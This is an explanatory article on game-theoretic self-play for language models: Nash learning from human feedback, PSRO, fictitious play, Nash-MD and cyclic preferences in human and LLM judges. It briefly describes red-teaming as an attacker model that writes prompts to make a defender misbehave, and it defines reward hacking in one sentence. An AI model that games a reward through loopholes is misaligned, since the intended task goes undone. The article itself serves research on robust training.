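# Equilibrium-seeking self-play in language model preference training and red-teaming

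## What are self-play, equilibrium and exploitability, and how do they apply to a language model?

Equilibrium-seeking self-play trains a language model as a player in a game, either against copies of itself or against a second model that learns alongside it. In preference training, a judge chooses between the model's answers and answers from other versions of the same model. In red-teaming, which means attacking a system to find its faults, an attacker model writes prompts meant to make a defender model misbehave, and both models learn from the result. Both applications take their algorithms from game theory and from programs that play poker, Go and StarCraft.

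An ordinary training run can show only that a model does well against the opponents or prompts used in training. Equilibrium-seeking self-play is attractive because it could offer a broader guarantee. In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy secures at least a fixed average payoff against every opponent, including ones that nobody has built yet. How much of that guarantee carries over to language models depends on the theorems' assumptions.

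### Zero-sum games and exploitability

In a two-player zero-sum game, whatever one player gains the other loses. If the two payoffs add up to some other fixed number, as win probabilities add up to one, the game is constant-sum and the same theory applies. A pure strategy always makes the same choice, while a mixed strategy picks at random among choices with set probabilities. A best response is a strategy that does best against a fixed opponent. Two strategies form a Nash equilibrium when each is a best response to the other, so neither player can gain by changing only its own strategy. John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 shows that every finite two-player zero-sum game has an equilibrium. All equilibria of such a game give the same expected payoff, called the value of the game, and a player who uses an equilibrium strategy receives at least that value on average against any opponent.

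Take rock-paper-scissors, with 1 point for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a tie. Its only equilibrium is for both players to choose each move with probability one third, and its value is 0. Now suppose that a player overplays rock, choosing it half the time and the other two moves a quarter of the time each. An opponent who knows this has three options:

| Reply | Chance of winning | Chance of losing | Expected payoff |
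|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 1/4 (against scissors) | 1/4 (against paper) | 0 |
| Paper | 1/2 (against rock) | 1/4 (against scissors) | +1/4 |
| Scissors | 1/4 (against paper) | 1/2 (against rock) | −1/4 |

The best response is to play paper every time, which gains a quarter of a point per round on average. That gain over the value of the game is the exploitability of the rock-heavy strategy. But a player who always plays paper is much easier to beat than the rock-heavy player, because an opponent who plays scissors wins a full point every round. Training a model only to beat its current opponent can therefore make it more exploitable.

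Published exploitability figures follow different conventions. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) adds up how far each player falls short of the game value against a best response, a sum called NashConv, and divides it by the number of players. In two-player zero-sum games, the undivided sum is often called exploitability too, as *Policy Space Response Oracles* (Bighashdel, Wang and colleagues, 2024) notes, and theorists call it the duality gap. If both players use the rock-heavy strategy, the sum is 1/2 and the average is 1/4. In a preference game, the payoff is a win rate, and exploitability is the highest win rate that any opponent reaches, minus one half. Counting ties as half a win, an opponent who always plays paper wins 62.5 per cent of rounds against the rock-heavy strategy, so the same strategy has an exploitability of 0.125.

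Low exploitability is also different from strength. Timbers and colleagues point out that a strong chess program that loses to one line of play is as exploitable as a program that always resigns. In their experiments, an agent for Leduc poker, a miniature form of the game, had a NashConv of 4.78 after 100,000 episodes of ordinary reinforcement learning, slightly worse than the 4.74 of a player that moves at random. They could compute those numbers exactly because Leduc poker is tiny. Finding an exact best response requires a pass through the entire game tree, which is infeasible for heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em, with its roughly 10^160 decision points. In large games, researchers instead train an opponent to exploit the fixed strategy and record how well it does. The result is a lower bound on exploitability, because a better opponent might gain more.

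### Fictitious play, PSRO and league training

The simplest form of self-play trains a strategy against its own latest version. It learns fast, but in a game with cycles it can keep moving from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock forever. Older game-theory methods deal with this by making the learner respond to more than the latest opponent.

In fictitious play, which George W. Brown proposed around 1950, each player keeps a tally of the opponent's past moves and treats it as a mixed strategy. Every round, each player makes the move that does best against that mixture, then adds the opponent's latest move to the tally. Robinson (1951) proved in *An Iterative Method of Solving a Game* that the players' average strategies get arbitrarily close to equilibrium play in any finite two-player zero-sum game.

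The proof applies only to the averages. Wang (2025) shows in *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play* that in rock-paper-scissors, both players choose rock once, paper three times, scissors five times, rock seven times, and so on in ever longer runs. After 900 rounds, each has played 280 rocks, 300 papers and 320 scissors, and by Wang's formulas a best response to that mixture gains only about 0.02 points a round. But the last 59 moves were all scissors and the next 61 will all be rock, so an opponent who plays against the current move instead of the average can win every round. Applied literally to language models, fictitious play would therefore mean storing every past model and drawing one at random for each answer. Methods with last-iterate convergence, in which the current policy itself approaches equilibrium, exist largely to avoid this.

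Robinson's theorem also gives no useful bound on how long convergence takes. In rock-paper-scissors the duality gap shrinks like t^(−1/2) after t rounds, so reducing it to a tenth takes a hundred times as many rounds. Samuel Karlin conjectured in 1959 that this rate holds generally, but Wang refuted the conjecture with a ten-move game in which the gap shrinks like t^(−1/3). *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play* (Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono, 2026) constructs, for every whole number k from 2 upwards, a game with (k+1)² − 5 moves and a gap of order t^(−1/k). At k = 8 the game has 76 moves, and halving the gap takes about 256 times as many rounds. These are deliberately constructed worst cases, and fictitious play provably converges faster in some families of games, but nobody has a general test for which games are fast.

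Policy-space response oracles, or PSRO, come from Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*. The method treats whole policies, such as trained neural networks, as the moves of a smaller game:

1. Start each player with a small set of policies, for example a single one that acts at random.
2. Play the policies against each other and record the average payoffs in a table.
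3. Compute a mixture over each player's set from the table, usually a Nash equilibrium of the small game.
4. For each player, train a new policy to do as well as possible against the opponent's mixture, add it to the set, and return to step 2.

In rock-paper-scissors, if both players start with only rock, the best response is paper. With only rock and paper, the equilibrium is to always play paper, and the best response to that is scissors. Once all three moves are in the table, the equilibrium is to play each a third of the time. No response gains anything against that, so the procedure stops. Changing the rule in step 3 gives a different algorithm. For example, if the rule gives all past policies equal weight, PSRO becomes fictitious play.

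If the game is finite and every best response is exact, PSRO with an equilibrium mixture stops at a Nash equilibrium of the full game. It stops only when no strategy, inside or outside the sets, beats the current mixtures, which is the definition of equilibrium. It must eventually stop because a finite game has only so many strategies to add, though in the worst case it adds all of them, as in rock-paper-scissors. With approximate best responses, stopping proves much less, because a better reply may exist even when a training run fails to find one. Bighashdel and colleagues report that such a result is called a "resource-bounded" equilibrium, meaning that nobody has shown, with the resources available, that it isn't an equilibrium.

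League training is the larger, more heuristic version that Vinyals and colleagues describe in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, the paper on DeepMind's AlphaStar. Main agents train against themselves and a growing pool of past players, with extra weight on those that beat them, while exploiter agents train to find weaknesses in the main agents or in the whole pool. The evidence for league training is experimental. In a simplified setup, naive self-play produced highly rated agents that could no longer reliably beat their predecessors. Their lowest win rate against any past version, averaged over training, was 46 per cent, compared with about 70 per cent for the variants that also trained against old versions. Vinyals and colleagues add that AlphaStar's matches against human players do not directly measure how exploitable it would be under repeated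 play.

### A language model as a player

A language model generates text one token (a word or fragment of a word) at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution. The product of these token probabilities is π(y | x), the probability of a complete response y to a prompt x. In game terms, the model is a policy, the prompt is the situation, and the response is the move. The strategy is mixed because the model chooses its response at random. Vocabularies are finite and responses have a maximum length, so the game is finite and the theorems above apply in principle. But with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^500 possible responses of 100 tokens, so no one can list them all or compute an exact best response. Any PSRO or fictitious play with language models therefore relies on approximate best responses, which come from further training.

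Choosing the payoff is a separate problem. A programmer can write down the rules of poker, but not a formula for a helpful answer. A crude formula can lead to reward hacking, in which a system collects reward through a loophole without doing the intended task. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) replaces the formula with human judgements, as Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) explain in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. In the usual version for language models, people see two responses to the same prompt and pick the one they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns from these choices to score responses, and reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to produce higher-scoring responses.

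The step from choices to scores rests on the Bradley-Terry model. It assumes that each response has a single score r(x, y) and that the probability of one response being preferred to another depends only on the difference:

P(y ≻ y' | x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(x, y) − r(x, y')))).

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50 per cent probability of being preferred. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring response's probability to 73 per cent, and a lead of two raises it to 88 per cent. Training adjusts the reward model's scores to make the recorded human choices as probable as possible. Scores always put responses in a single order, so they cannot represent a population in which majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

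A reward model is reliable only near the kind of text on which people gave their judgements, and reinforcement learning can push a policy far away from it. RLHF therefore usually includes a penalty for leaving a fixed starting model, the reference policy π_ref. Training maximises

average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where the KL divergence is the average, over responses drawn from π, of log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)). It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as π concentrates on responses that the reference policy rarely gives. The coefficient β sets the price of moving away. Suppose that the reference policy gives two responses a probability of one half each and that one of them scores a point higher. With β = 1 the optimal policy picks the better response 73 per cent of the time, at a divergence of 0.11 nats. With β = 0.1 it picks that response more than 99.99 per cent of the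 time, at 0.69 nats. AlphaStar's training had a similar term, which held its agents near a policy that had learned from human games. In a game, such a penalty changes the payoffs, and with them the equilibrium.

Red-teaming needs a different kind of judge, usually a classifier or another language model, to decide whether a response counts as misbehaviour. The common measure is the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts in which the defender misbehaves, or the share of test cases when each case includes several attempts. On a fixed list of attacks, this measures the defender against one fixed opponent. An adaptive attacker, trained or tuned against the defender under test, is an approximate best response, and its success rate is a lower bound on the best possible attacker's success rate.

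### The preference game and the red-teaming game

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) replaces the single score with a preference model, a function that takes a prompt and two responses and returns the probability P(y ≻ y' | x) that a person prefers the first. In the preference game, which is symmetric, one player chooses a policy π and the other a policy π'. Both policies answer the same prompts, and each player's payoff is the rate at which its policy's answers win. The two rates sum to one, so the game is constant-sum, and because the players have the same options, its value is one half. An equilibrium policy therefore wins at least half the time against any other policy, averaged over prompts and as judged by the preference model. Both players can use the same equilibrium policy, so a single network can train by playing current or past copies of itself.

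In the red-teaming game, the attacker writes a prompt and the defender reads it before answering. Because the defender sees the attacker's move, it does not need to randomize as a rock-paper-scissors player does. In principle, it could pick the best answer to each prompt separately, however the attacker chose the prompts. But a real defender uses one set of weights for all prompts and trains on a small sample of them, so an attacker can search for prompts where that training did not generalize. Self-play here means that the attacker and defender learn at the same time, whether or not they share weights.

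The value of the game between attacker and defender need not be one half, and the game is zero-sum only if the attacker's reward is exactly the defender's loss. A defender that refuses every request is safe but useless, so developers may also reward it for helping with harmless requests. They may also reward the attacker for variety, so that it doesn't keep repeating one successful prompt. If these added rewards stop the payoffs from summing to a constant, the game can still have an equilibrium, but playing an equilibrium strategy no longer guarantees a fixed payoff against every opponent.

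## Why treat human preferences as a game rather than a score?

Preference training with Bradley-Terry scores searches for the highest-scoring response. Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) instead seeks an equilibrium of the preference game. Munos and colleagues support this approach by arguing that scores cannot represent cyclic preferences, that fitted scores depend on which responses the annotators compared, and that the policy with the highest average score may still lose to another policy. These arguments rest on different assumptions, and the one about cycles matters in practice only if preferences are actually cyclic.

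### The max-min objective

The payoff in the preference game is a policy's win rate, which averages the preference model's probabilities over prompts and responses:

P(π ≻ π') is the average of P(y ≻ y' | x), where x comes from a fixed set of prompts, y from π and y' from π'.

The preference model has to be antisymmetric, meaning that P(y ≻ y' | x) = 1 − P(y' ≻ y | x). The order of the two responses then makes no difference, and every policy ties with itself at one half. The objective is

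π* = the π that maximises the minimum, over all π', of P(π ≻ π').

π* is the policy with the highest win rate against its own toughest opponent. By the minimax theorem, this win rate is the value of the game, one half.

When both players use π*, each wins exactly half the time and neither gains by switching, so the pair is a Nash equilibrium. To test a candidate policy, it is enough to play it against each single response, because its result against a mix of responses is a weighted average of those results. The argument doesn't require responses to have scores, and it holds even if preferences form cycles.

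### Origins in voting theory and web search

Voting theorists knew this solution decades earlier as a maximal lottery, a term that *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) traces to Fishburn's 1984 work. One candidate's margin over another is the share of voters who prefer it minus the share who prefer the other. A maximal lottery assigns probabilities to the candidates so that the average margin against every rival is at least zero. According to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), the NLHF solution coincides with a maximal lottery when there is a single prompt, a finite list of responses and no penalty for leaving the reference policy. If there is a Condorcet winner, meaning a candidate that beats every other in head-to-head votes, the lottery picks it with certainty.

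Voters can be indifferent between two options, while annotators usually have to choose one. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) shows that forced choices still lead to the maximal lottery if indifferent people choose at random.

Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues (2015), in *Contextual Dueling Bandits*, arrived at the same idea through web search. In a dueling bandit problem, a learner repeatedly picks two options, such as two ways of ranking search results, and finds out only which one the user preferred. Most earlier algorithms assumed that a Condorcet winner exists. In simulations of users' clicks on sets of options drawn from 136 ranking methods, the chance that a set had a Condorcet winner fell rapidly as the sets grew. Dudík and colleagues proposed seeking a "von Neumann winner" instead, a randomized choice that always exists and beats or ties with every option. In more than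 a million simulated preference tables, the von Neumann winner usually used one option or three, and never more than five.

Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024), in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, brought the idea to RLHF at about the same time as Munos and colleagues. They call it the minimax winner and trace it to a 1965 work by Kreweras. In their motivating example, raters are split evenly between two options. A small error in the data gives one option a slightly higher score, and a model trained on that score then produces that option almost every time. Swamy and colleagues assume that any mixture of allowed policies is also allowed, which may not hold for a neural network of limited size. They tested their self-play algorithm on simulated control tasks, not on language models.

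### An example with three types of annotator

Munos and colleagues illustrate the difference with three responses and three types of annotator. Type 1 always prefers y2 to y1, type 2 always prefers y1 to y3, and type 3 always prefers y3 to y2. Each type is equally likely to choose either response in the other two pairs. Type 1 makes up 1/3 − ε of the population, and each of the others makes up 1/3 + ε/2.

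With ε = 0.1, the shares are 23.3, 38.3 and 38.3 per cent. The probability that y2 beats y1 is 0.617, which is 0.233 from type 1 plus half of the remaining 0.767. The same calculation gives 0.692 for both y1 over y3 and y3 over y2, so the population's preferences form a cycle.

| Policy | Win rate against y1 | Against y2 | Against y3 | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always y1 | 0.500 | 0.383 | 0.692 | 0.117 |
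| Always y2 | 0.617 | 0.500 | 0.308 | 0.192 |
| Always y3 | 0.308 | 0.692 | 0.500 | 0.192 |
| Equilibrium mixture | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0 |

If the annotators compare all pairs equally often, the best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores are about 0.10 for y1, 0 for y3 and −0.10 for y2. These scores imply that y1 beats y2 55 per cent of the time, but it wins only 38.3 per cent. A policy that only maximises the score always answers y1, and an opponent that always answers y2 beats it 61.7 per cent of the time.

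In the equilibrium of a three-way cycle, each response's probability is proportional to the winning margin between the other two. The margins here are 0.117 for y2 over y1 and 0.192 for each of the other pairs. Dividing each margin by their sum gives probabilities of 0.383 for y1, 0.383 for y2 and 0.233 for y3. No response wins more than half the time against that mixture.

The score-based solution is also unstable. When ε drops from just above zero to just below it, the highest score moves from y1 to y2 and the policy switches completely, while the equilibrium probabilities barely change. Munos and colleagues regard the equilibrium mixture as better aligned with a diverse population.

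The usual KL penalty reduces the contrast. With β = 0.1 and a reference policy that gives the three responses equal probability, the score-based policy would choose y1 about 67 per cent of the time, y3 24 per cent and y2 9 per cent. Its exploitability would be only about 0.04. This low exploitability depends on the reference policy, which here is already close to the equilibrium.

### How scores depend on the training data

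If the Bradley-Terry model is exactly right, the same scores fit every collection of comparisons, but otherwise the fitted scores are a compromise that depends on which pairs appear in the data. Munos and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, the best-fitting scores reproduce each response's average win rate against the policy that generated the data. They don't necessarily reproduce the result of any particular pairing. When that policy gives all responses equal probability, the response with the best average win rate, which voting theorists call the Borda winner, gets the highest score.

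Suppose the data in the three-type example come from a policy that gives y2 half the time and y1 and y3 a quarter of the time each. Against this policy, y3 wins 54.8 per cent of comparisons, y1 wins 49.0 per cent and y2 wins 48.1 per cent. Response y3 now gets the highest score, although the annotators and responses are the same as before. A preference model would learn the same three pairwise probabilities from either dataset.

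Developers often alternate between training a policy and collecting new comparisons of its answers. Munos and colleagues argue that a reward model has to be relearned after each round, while a preference model can be kept and extended. The claim that a preference model is independent of the data assumes that it can represent every pairwise probability exactly and has unlimited data. They acknowledge that with a real network and a finite dataset, accuracy on a given pair still depends on how many similar pairs were in the data. A preference model trained on one policy's answers must extrapolate to another's, just as a reward model must. Munos and colleagues expect the preference model to depend "significantly less" on the data, but they did not measure this.

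### How scores can mislead without cycles

Munos and colleagues also give an example in which the Bradley-Terry model is exactly true. The scores are 0 for y1, log 9 ≈ 2.20 for y2 and log 2 ≈ 0.69 for y3. An unconstrained policy should always answer y2, which has the highest score and the highest win rate.

If the policy must answer y1 twice as often as y2, then answering y1 two thirds of the time and y2 one third gives an average score of 0.73, slightly better than the 0.69 from always answering y3. But y3 beats that mixture in 50 out of 99 comparisons. The two measures disagree because a win rate cannot rise above 100 per cent, so the large score of y2 raises the average score more than it raises the chance of winning.

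This argument holds only if the policy is restricted. Munos and colleagues note that a strong KL penalty can act as such a restriction, so the problem could arise in ordinary RLHF. In their example, though, the preferred policy wins by only half a percentage point.

Even when there is no cycle, scores can go wrong without any restriction if the Bradley-Terry model is false. Suppose that 55 per cent of people rank y1 first, the other 45 per cent rank it last, and 95 per cent of people prefer y2 to y3. Then y1 beats each rival 55 per cent of the time, so the equilibrium policy always answers y1. But y2 wins 70 per cent of its comparisons on average, and a Bradley-Terry model fitted to evenly sampled data gives it the highest score. It isn't obvious that y1 is the better answer, because at most 5 per cent of people rank y2 last, while the equilibrium policy always gives 45 per cent of people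 their least preferred answer.

### Do people have cyclic preferences?

A population can have cyclic preferences even if every member is consistent. Munos and colleagues give the standard example of three people whose rankings are y1 > y2 > y3, y2 > y3 > y1, and y3 > y1 > y2. Two of the three prefer y1 to y2, two prefer y2 to y3, and two prefer y3 to y1. Anyone who trains a single preference model on many annotators' choices could run into this problem.

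One person's preferences can form a cycle when the options differ in several ways. *Transitivity in health utility measurement* describes a classroom experiment in which 98 economics students chose between health outcomes that differed in the risk of immediate death, the years of life gained and the number of days with migraine. The experimenters set the values so that anyone who always chose the option better on most of these attributes would have cyclic preferences. A rater who compares responses on accuracy, tone and length in the same way could also have cyclic preferences.

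Since Tversky's 1969 experiments, psychologists have debated how often preferences violate transitivity. *Advancing preference testing in humans and animals* cites analyses by Regenwetter and colleagues for the view that violations are relatively scarce. Part of the dispute is about how to count them. In a commentary on the brain-imaging study *Neural signatures of intransitive preferences*, Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter (2015) object that the study's index of intransitivity has no basis in a quantitative model of choice. They reclassified the participants using established criteria. One criterion, weak stochastic transitivity, allows some inconsistency. It requires that a person who chooses A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, also chooses A over C at least half the time.

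The distinction matters because random variation can look like a cycle. Suppose Bradley-Terry scores fit someone's choices exactly, and the person picks A over B 55 per cent of the time and B over C 55 per cent of the time. The scores then imply that the person picks A over C 59.9 per cent of the time. If an experimenter asks about each pair once, the answers will form a cycle about 24 per cent of the time, even though the underlying probabilities contain none. An NLHF preference model is supposed to learn those probabilities, so counting cycles in single choices can greatly overstate the case for using one.

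There is little direct evidence on whether people who rate language model answers have intransitive preferences. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) notes the lack of a curated dataset of such preferences. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) tested a more general preference model on cyclic data, but the cycles were artificial. The researchers took responses with separate ratings for qualities such as honesty and helpfulness, then changed which quality decided each comparison until a cycle appeared. This produced four datasets of 216 to 363 examples, which can be used to test whether a model can represent cycles but don't measure how often annotators produce them.

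### Do language model judges have cyclic preferences?

Language models often stand in for human judges, and they are easier to test. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, used the instructions from AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a judge model compares other models' answers. They chose four groups of three models and had the judge compare all three pairs of answers to each instruction. The judge saw each pair in both orders, twice per order, and they averaged the probabilities that it gave. They then counted the instructions on which the resulting preferences broke transitivity:

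| Models whose answers the judge compared | GPT-4-Turbo as judge | GPT-3.5-Turbo as judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Qwen1.5-72B, Mistral-7B (clear gaps) | 4.0% | 21.4% |
| GPT-4o, Qwen1.5-72B, Claude 3 Sonnet (last two similar) | 6.0% | 22.5% |
| Yi-34B, Qwen1.5-72B, Mistral-7B (first two similar) | 4.0% | 22.9% |
| Qwen1.5-72B, Claude 3 Sonnet, GPT-4 (all similar) | 8.5% | 20.9% |

A judge that tossed a coin for each pair would produce a cycle 25 per cent of the time, so GPT-3.5-Turbo was close to guessing. On more than 96 per cent of the instructions, the order of the answers changed at least one of its preferences. GPT-4-Turbo was much more consistent but still produced some cycles on instructions where the order made no difference. Xu and colleagues conclude that position bias is only part of the cause. Asking the judge to reason step by step reduced position bias but led to more cycles.

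Later judges also vary. On long answers to questions, *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) reports cycle rates of 4.7 per cent for GPT-4o, 12.2 per cent for Llama-4 and 15.3 per cent for Gemini-2.5. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* reports 2.0 per cent for GPT-4o on another dataset, when the judge rated each pair on a five-point scale and the researchers averaged over its possible ratings. These studies count cycles differently, so their figures cannot be used to rank judges across studies, but they suggest that cycle rates depend on how the judge is questioned as well as on the judge itself.

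When Xu and colleagues averaged GPT-4-Turbo's preferences over all instructions, they found no cycles among 20 models, only milder departures from the Bradley-Terry model. For example, GPT-4-Turbo's answers tied with GPT-4o's, which beat Claude 3 Opus's 68 per cent of the time. Under Bradley-Terry, GPT-4-Turbo's answers should also have beaten Claude 3 Opus's 68 per cent of the time, but they won 72 per cent. This is reassuring for leaderboards but less so for the preference game, where an opponent can choose a different response to every prompt and so exploit cycles on single prompts that cancel out in the average.

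### Are the cycles noise, and do they matter?

Some developers treat cycles as faults in the data. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes a family of reward models, attributes cycles to clusters of inconsistent labels on similar prompts and responses. The developers filter out doubtful comparisons and keep the Bradley-Terry model as a smooth approximation to what remains. This is sensible if the cycles come from position bias or careless labelling, because an equilibrium policy would otherwise randomize between answers to fit the judge's errors.

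*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) offers a different explanation for cycles. A model may follow one consistent ranking in some samples and another in others, and pooling the samples can then produce a cycle, just as pooling the choices of consistent people can. In that case the cycle reflects real preferences. Instead of filtering or game-solving, a developer could train on the separate rankings, which the paper's statistical model recovers from the pooled choices.

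Even a genuine cycle in preferences may not change the equilibrium. A cycle among poor answers means no score can represent the preferences exactly, but if one response beats all the others, the equilibrium policy still chooses it every time. Such a response becomes less likely as the number of close competitors grows. If a coin toss decided every majority, the chance of having one would be 75 per cent with three responses and 2 per cent with ten. Real majorities are far less random, but a language model has a vast number of possible responses.

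Ignoring a cycle matters less when the majorities in it are small. If each response beats the next 52 per cent of the time, a policy that settles on one of them has an exploitability of 0.02 within the cycle, compared with 0.117 in the three-type example. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, Xu and colleagues found cycles most often among models of similar quality, where majorities tend to be small. A policy that maximises a score would lose little in those cases, but much more where large groups of annotators disagree about what makes a good answer.

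## How do the algorithms reach an equilibrium without storing every past model?

Fictitious play guarantees convergence only for the average of all past policies. So do no-regret methods, which are learning rules whose average payoff approaches that of the best fixed choice in hindsight. Algorithms with last-iterate convergence don't need this average because their latest policy itself converges. They achieve this by changing the update rule, and most also change the game by adding a penalty for moving away from the reference policy.

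### What averaging would cost

The standard no-regret method is multiplicative weights. For a single prompt, each update is

π_{t+1}(y) = π_t(y) · exp(η(P(y ≻ π_t) − 1/2)) / Z,

where P(y ≻ π_t) is the win rate of response y against the current policy, η is the step size, and Z makes the new probabilities sum to one. Responses that beat the current policy gain probability. Mirror descent, a more general method, picks the policy π that maximises η · P(π ≻ π_t) − KL(π ‖ π_t), which gives exactly the same update in this game.

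With N possible responses, equal starting probabilities and a suitable step size, the average of the first T policies has an exploitability below √(ln N / (2T)). Guaranteeing an exploitability below 0.05 then takes about 220 updates with three responses, and about 230,000 with the 10^500 possible responses of 100 tokens. At two bytes per parameter, 230,000 copies of a model with 7 billion parameters would fill 3.2 petabytes. Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025), in *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)*, call storing every past model prohibitive. A developer could instead train one network to imitate the average policy, but the guarantee would then depend on how accurate the imitation was.

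### Why the latest policy can drift away

In the game with three types of annotator, one update of multiplicative weights with η = 1 looks like this:

| | y1 | y2 | y3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 0.383 | 0.383 | 0.233 |
| Current policy | 0.600 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| Win rate against the current policy | 0.515 | 0.532 | 0.423 |
| Policy after one update | 0.609 | 0.206 | 0.185 |

The current policy already uses y1 too often, but y1 still wins 51.5 per cent of the time against the policy, so its probability rises further. The KL divergence from the equilibrium to the policy rises by about 0.0007 nats from 0.1136.

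The same thing happens from any starting point in this game. Inserting the update into the definition of the KL divergence gives

KL(π* ‖ π_{t+1}) − KL(π* ‖ π_t) = log Z − η(P(π* ≻ π_t) − 1/2).

Suppose the equilibrium π* gives every response positive probability. No response can beat π*, and if any lost to it, π* would win less than half the time against itself, which is impossible. So every response ties with π*, which means that P(π* ≻ π_t) = 1/2 and the last term is zero. Z is the average of exp(η(P(y ≻ π_t) − 1/2)) over responses y drawn from π_t. The average exponent is zero because π_t ties with itself, so Z ≥ 1 by Jensen's inequality. Therefore log Z ≥ 0, and the divergence can never fall.

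For small steps, the rise is roughly η²/2 times the variance of the win rates, so a smaller step size slows the drift but does not reverse it. *Magnetic Preference Optimization* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the resulting cycle around the equilibrium and reports poor last-iterate convergence for standard deep reinforcement learning methods in Kuhn poker, a three-card game.

The proof requires an equilibrium that gives every response some probability, which is unrealistic for a language model because gibberish doesn't win half its comparisons with good answers. While the current policy still produces poor answers, π* beats it more than half the time, and the divergence can fall. If a single response beats all the others, the current policy converges to that response if the steps are small enough. The drift becomes a problem when the poor answers have almost disappeared and preferences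 among the remaining ones form a cycle.

### Nash-MD

Munos and colleagues stop the drift by solving a different game, in which each player pays for its own departure from the reference policy:

P_τ(π ≻ π') = P(π ≻ π') − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref) + τ · KL(π' ‖ π_ref).

The coefficient τ has the same role as β in RLHF. This regularised game has exactly one equilibrium, which usually differs from that of the original game. In the three-response game, setting τ = 0.1 with a uniform reference policy changes the equilibrium probabilities from 38, 38 and 23 per cent to about 40, 31 and 28 per cent.

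Their algorithm, Nash-MD (the letters stand for mirror descent), repeats two steps:

1. Form a geometric mixture of the current and reference policies, π̃_t(y) ∝ π_t(y)^(1−ητ) · π_ref(y)^(ητ).
2. Apply multiplicative weights to the mixture, with the mixture itself as the opponent: π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π̃_t(y) · exp(η P(y ≻ π̃_t)).

Training requires only the current and reference policies. Munos and colleagues prove that, with step size η_t = 2/(τ(t+2)), the KL divergence from the regularised equilibrium to the current policy is at most 8/(τ²(T+1)) after T steps.

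The proof follows this divergence through the two steps. Mixing in the reference policy multiplies it by at most 1 − ητ and adds at most ητ(KL(π* ‖ π_ref) − KL(π̃_t ‖ π_ref)). The second step adds at most η(1/2 − P(π* ≻ π̃_t)) + 2η². Except for 2η², the added terms combine into η(1/2 − P_τ(π* ≻ π̃_t)). This cannot be positive, because the regularised equilibrium scores at least one half against every policy. That leaves

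KL(π* ‖ π_{t+1}) ≤ (1 − ητ) · KL(π* ‖ π_t) + 2η².

The terms combine only because the win rate and the penalty refer to the same opponent, which is why Nash-MD plays against the mixture. With a constant step size, the bound shrinks geometrically to 2η/τ and stays there, so the theorem uses a decreasing step size.

With τ = 0.01, the theorem needs about 800,000 steps to guarantee a divergence of 0.1 nats. For the first 1,600 steps, its bound is above 50 nats, which is already the most that the reference policy can diverge from the equilibrium. That limit is 1/(2τ), because the equilibrium's win rate against the reference policy can exceed one half by at most one half, and this gain has to cover its KL penalty. Even at 0.1 nats, the policy's win rate against some opponent could still be 22 percentage points below the equilibrium's, by Pinsker's inequality, which converts KL divergence into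 a difference in probabilities. Guaranteeing a gap of at most one point would take 400 million steps. With τ = 0.1, the 800,000 and 400 million steps would each fall by a factor of 100. The real algorithm may converge much faster than this worst-case bound. The bound is also valuable for language models because it doesn't depend on the number of possible responses.

The version for language models departs from the theorem in two ways. First, the theorem mixes the probabilities of whole responses, but a language model generates one token at a time. Munos and colleagues therefore mix the two models' next-token probabilities, which gives a different policy. Suppose both models start with A or B equally often and always continue identically after A. After B, one model chooses between two continuations with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the other with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9. An equal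 mixture of whole responses starts with A 62.5 per cent of the time, because it gives more weight to beginnings after which the models agree. The token-by-token mixture starts with A half the time. Munos and colleagues leave the effect of this difference to future work. Second, they keep the weight on the reference policy fixed, at values such as 0.125 or 0.25, while in the theorem it falls from 1 to 0.125 within 14 steps and continues towards zero.

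### Online mirror descent, online IPO and Nash-EMA

Online mirror descent can be applied directly to the regularised game. It starts each update from the same mixture π̃_t but measures win rates against the current policy π_t:

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π̃_t(y) · exp(η P(y ≻ π_t)).

This is simpler for a language model, because both responses in a comparison come from the same policy. Under the general theory of online mirror descent, only the average of the policies over training is guaranteed to converge. Munos and colleagues cite a result that the last policy itself converges under the same update in MTPO, a method for conversations with several turns. However, the speed of convergence in that result depends on the inverse of the smallest positive probability in the reference policy. If 10^500 responses have positive probability, the smallest is at most 10^−500, so its inverse is at least 10^500.

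Online IPO is a practical version of this method. Identity preference optimisation (IPO) trains a policy on pairs of responses without a reward model, and in the online version the current policy generates the pairs. Calandriello and colleagues showed in 2024 that the expected gradient of online IPO equals that of self-play in the regularised game. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues, 2025) adds that the gradients also match on individual samples, apart from scaling and clipping. So a developer who runs online IPO is already running a simple form of equilibrium-seeking self-play.

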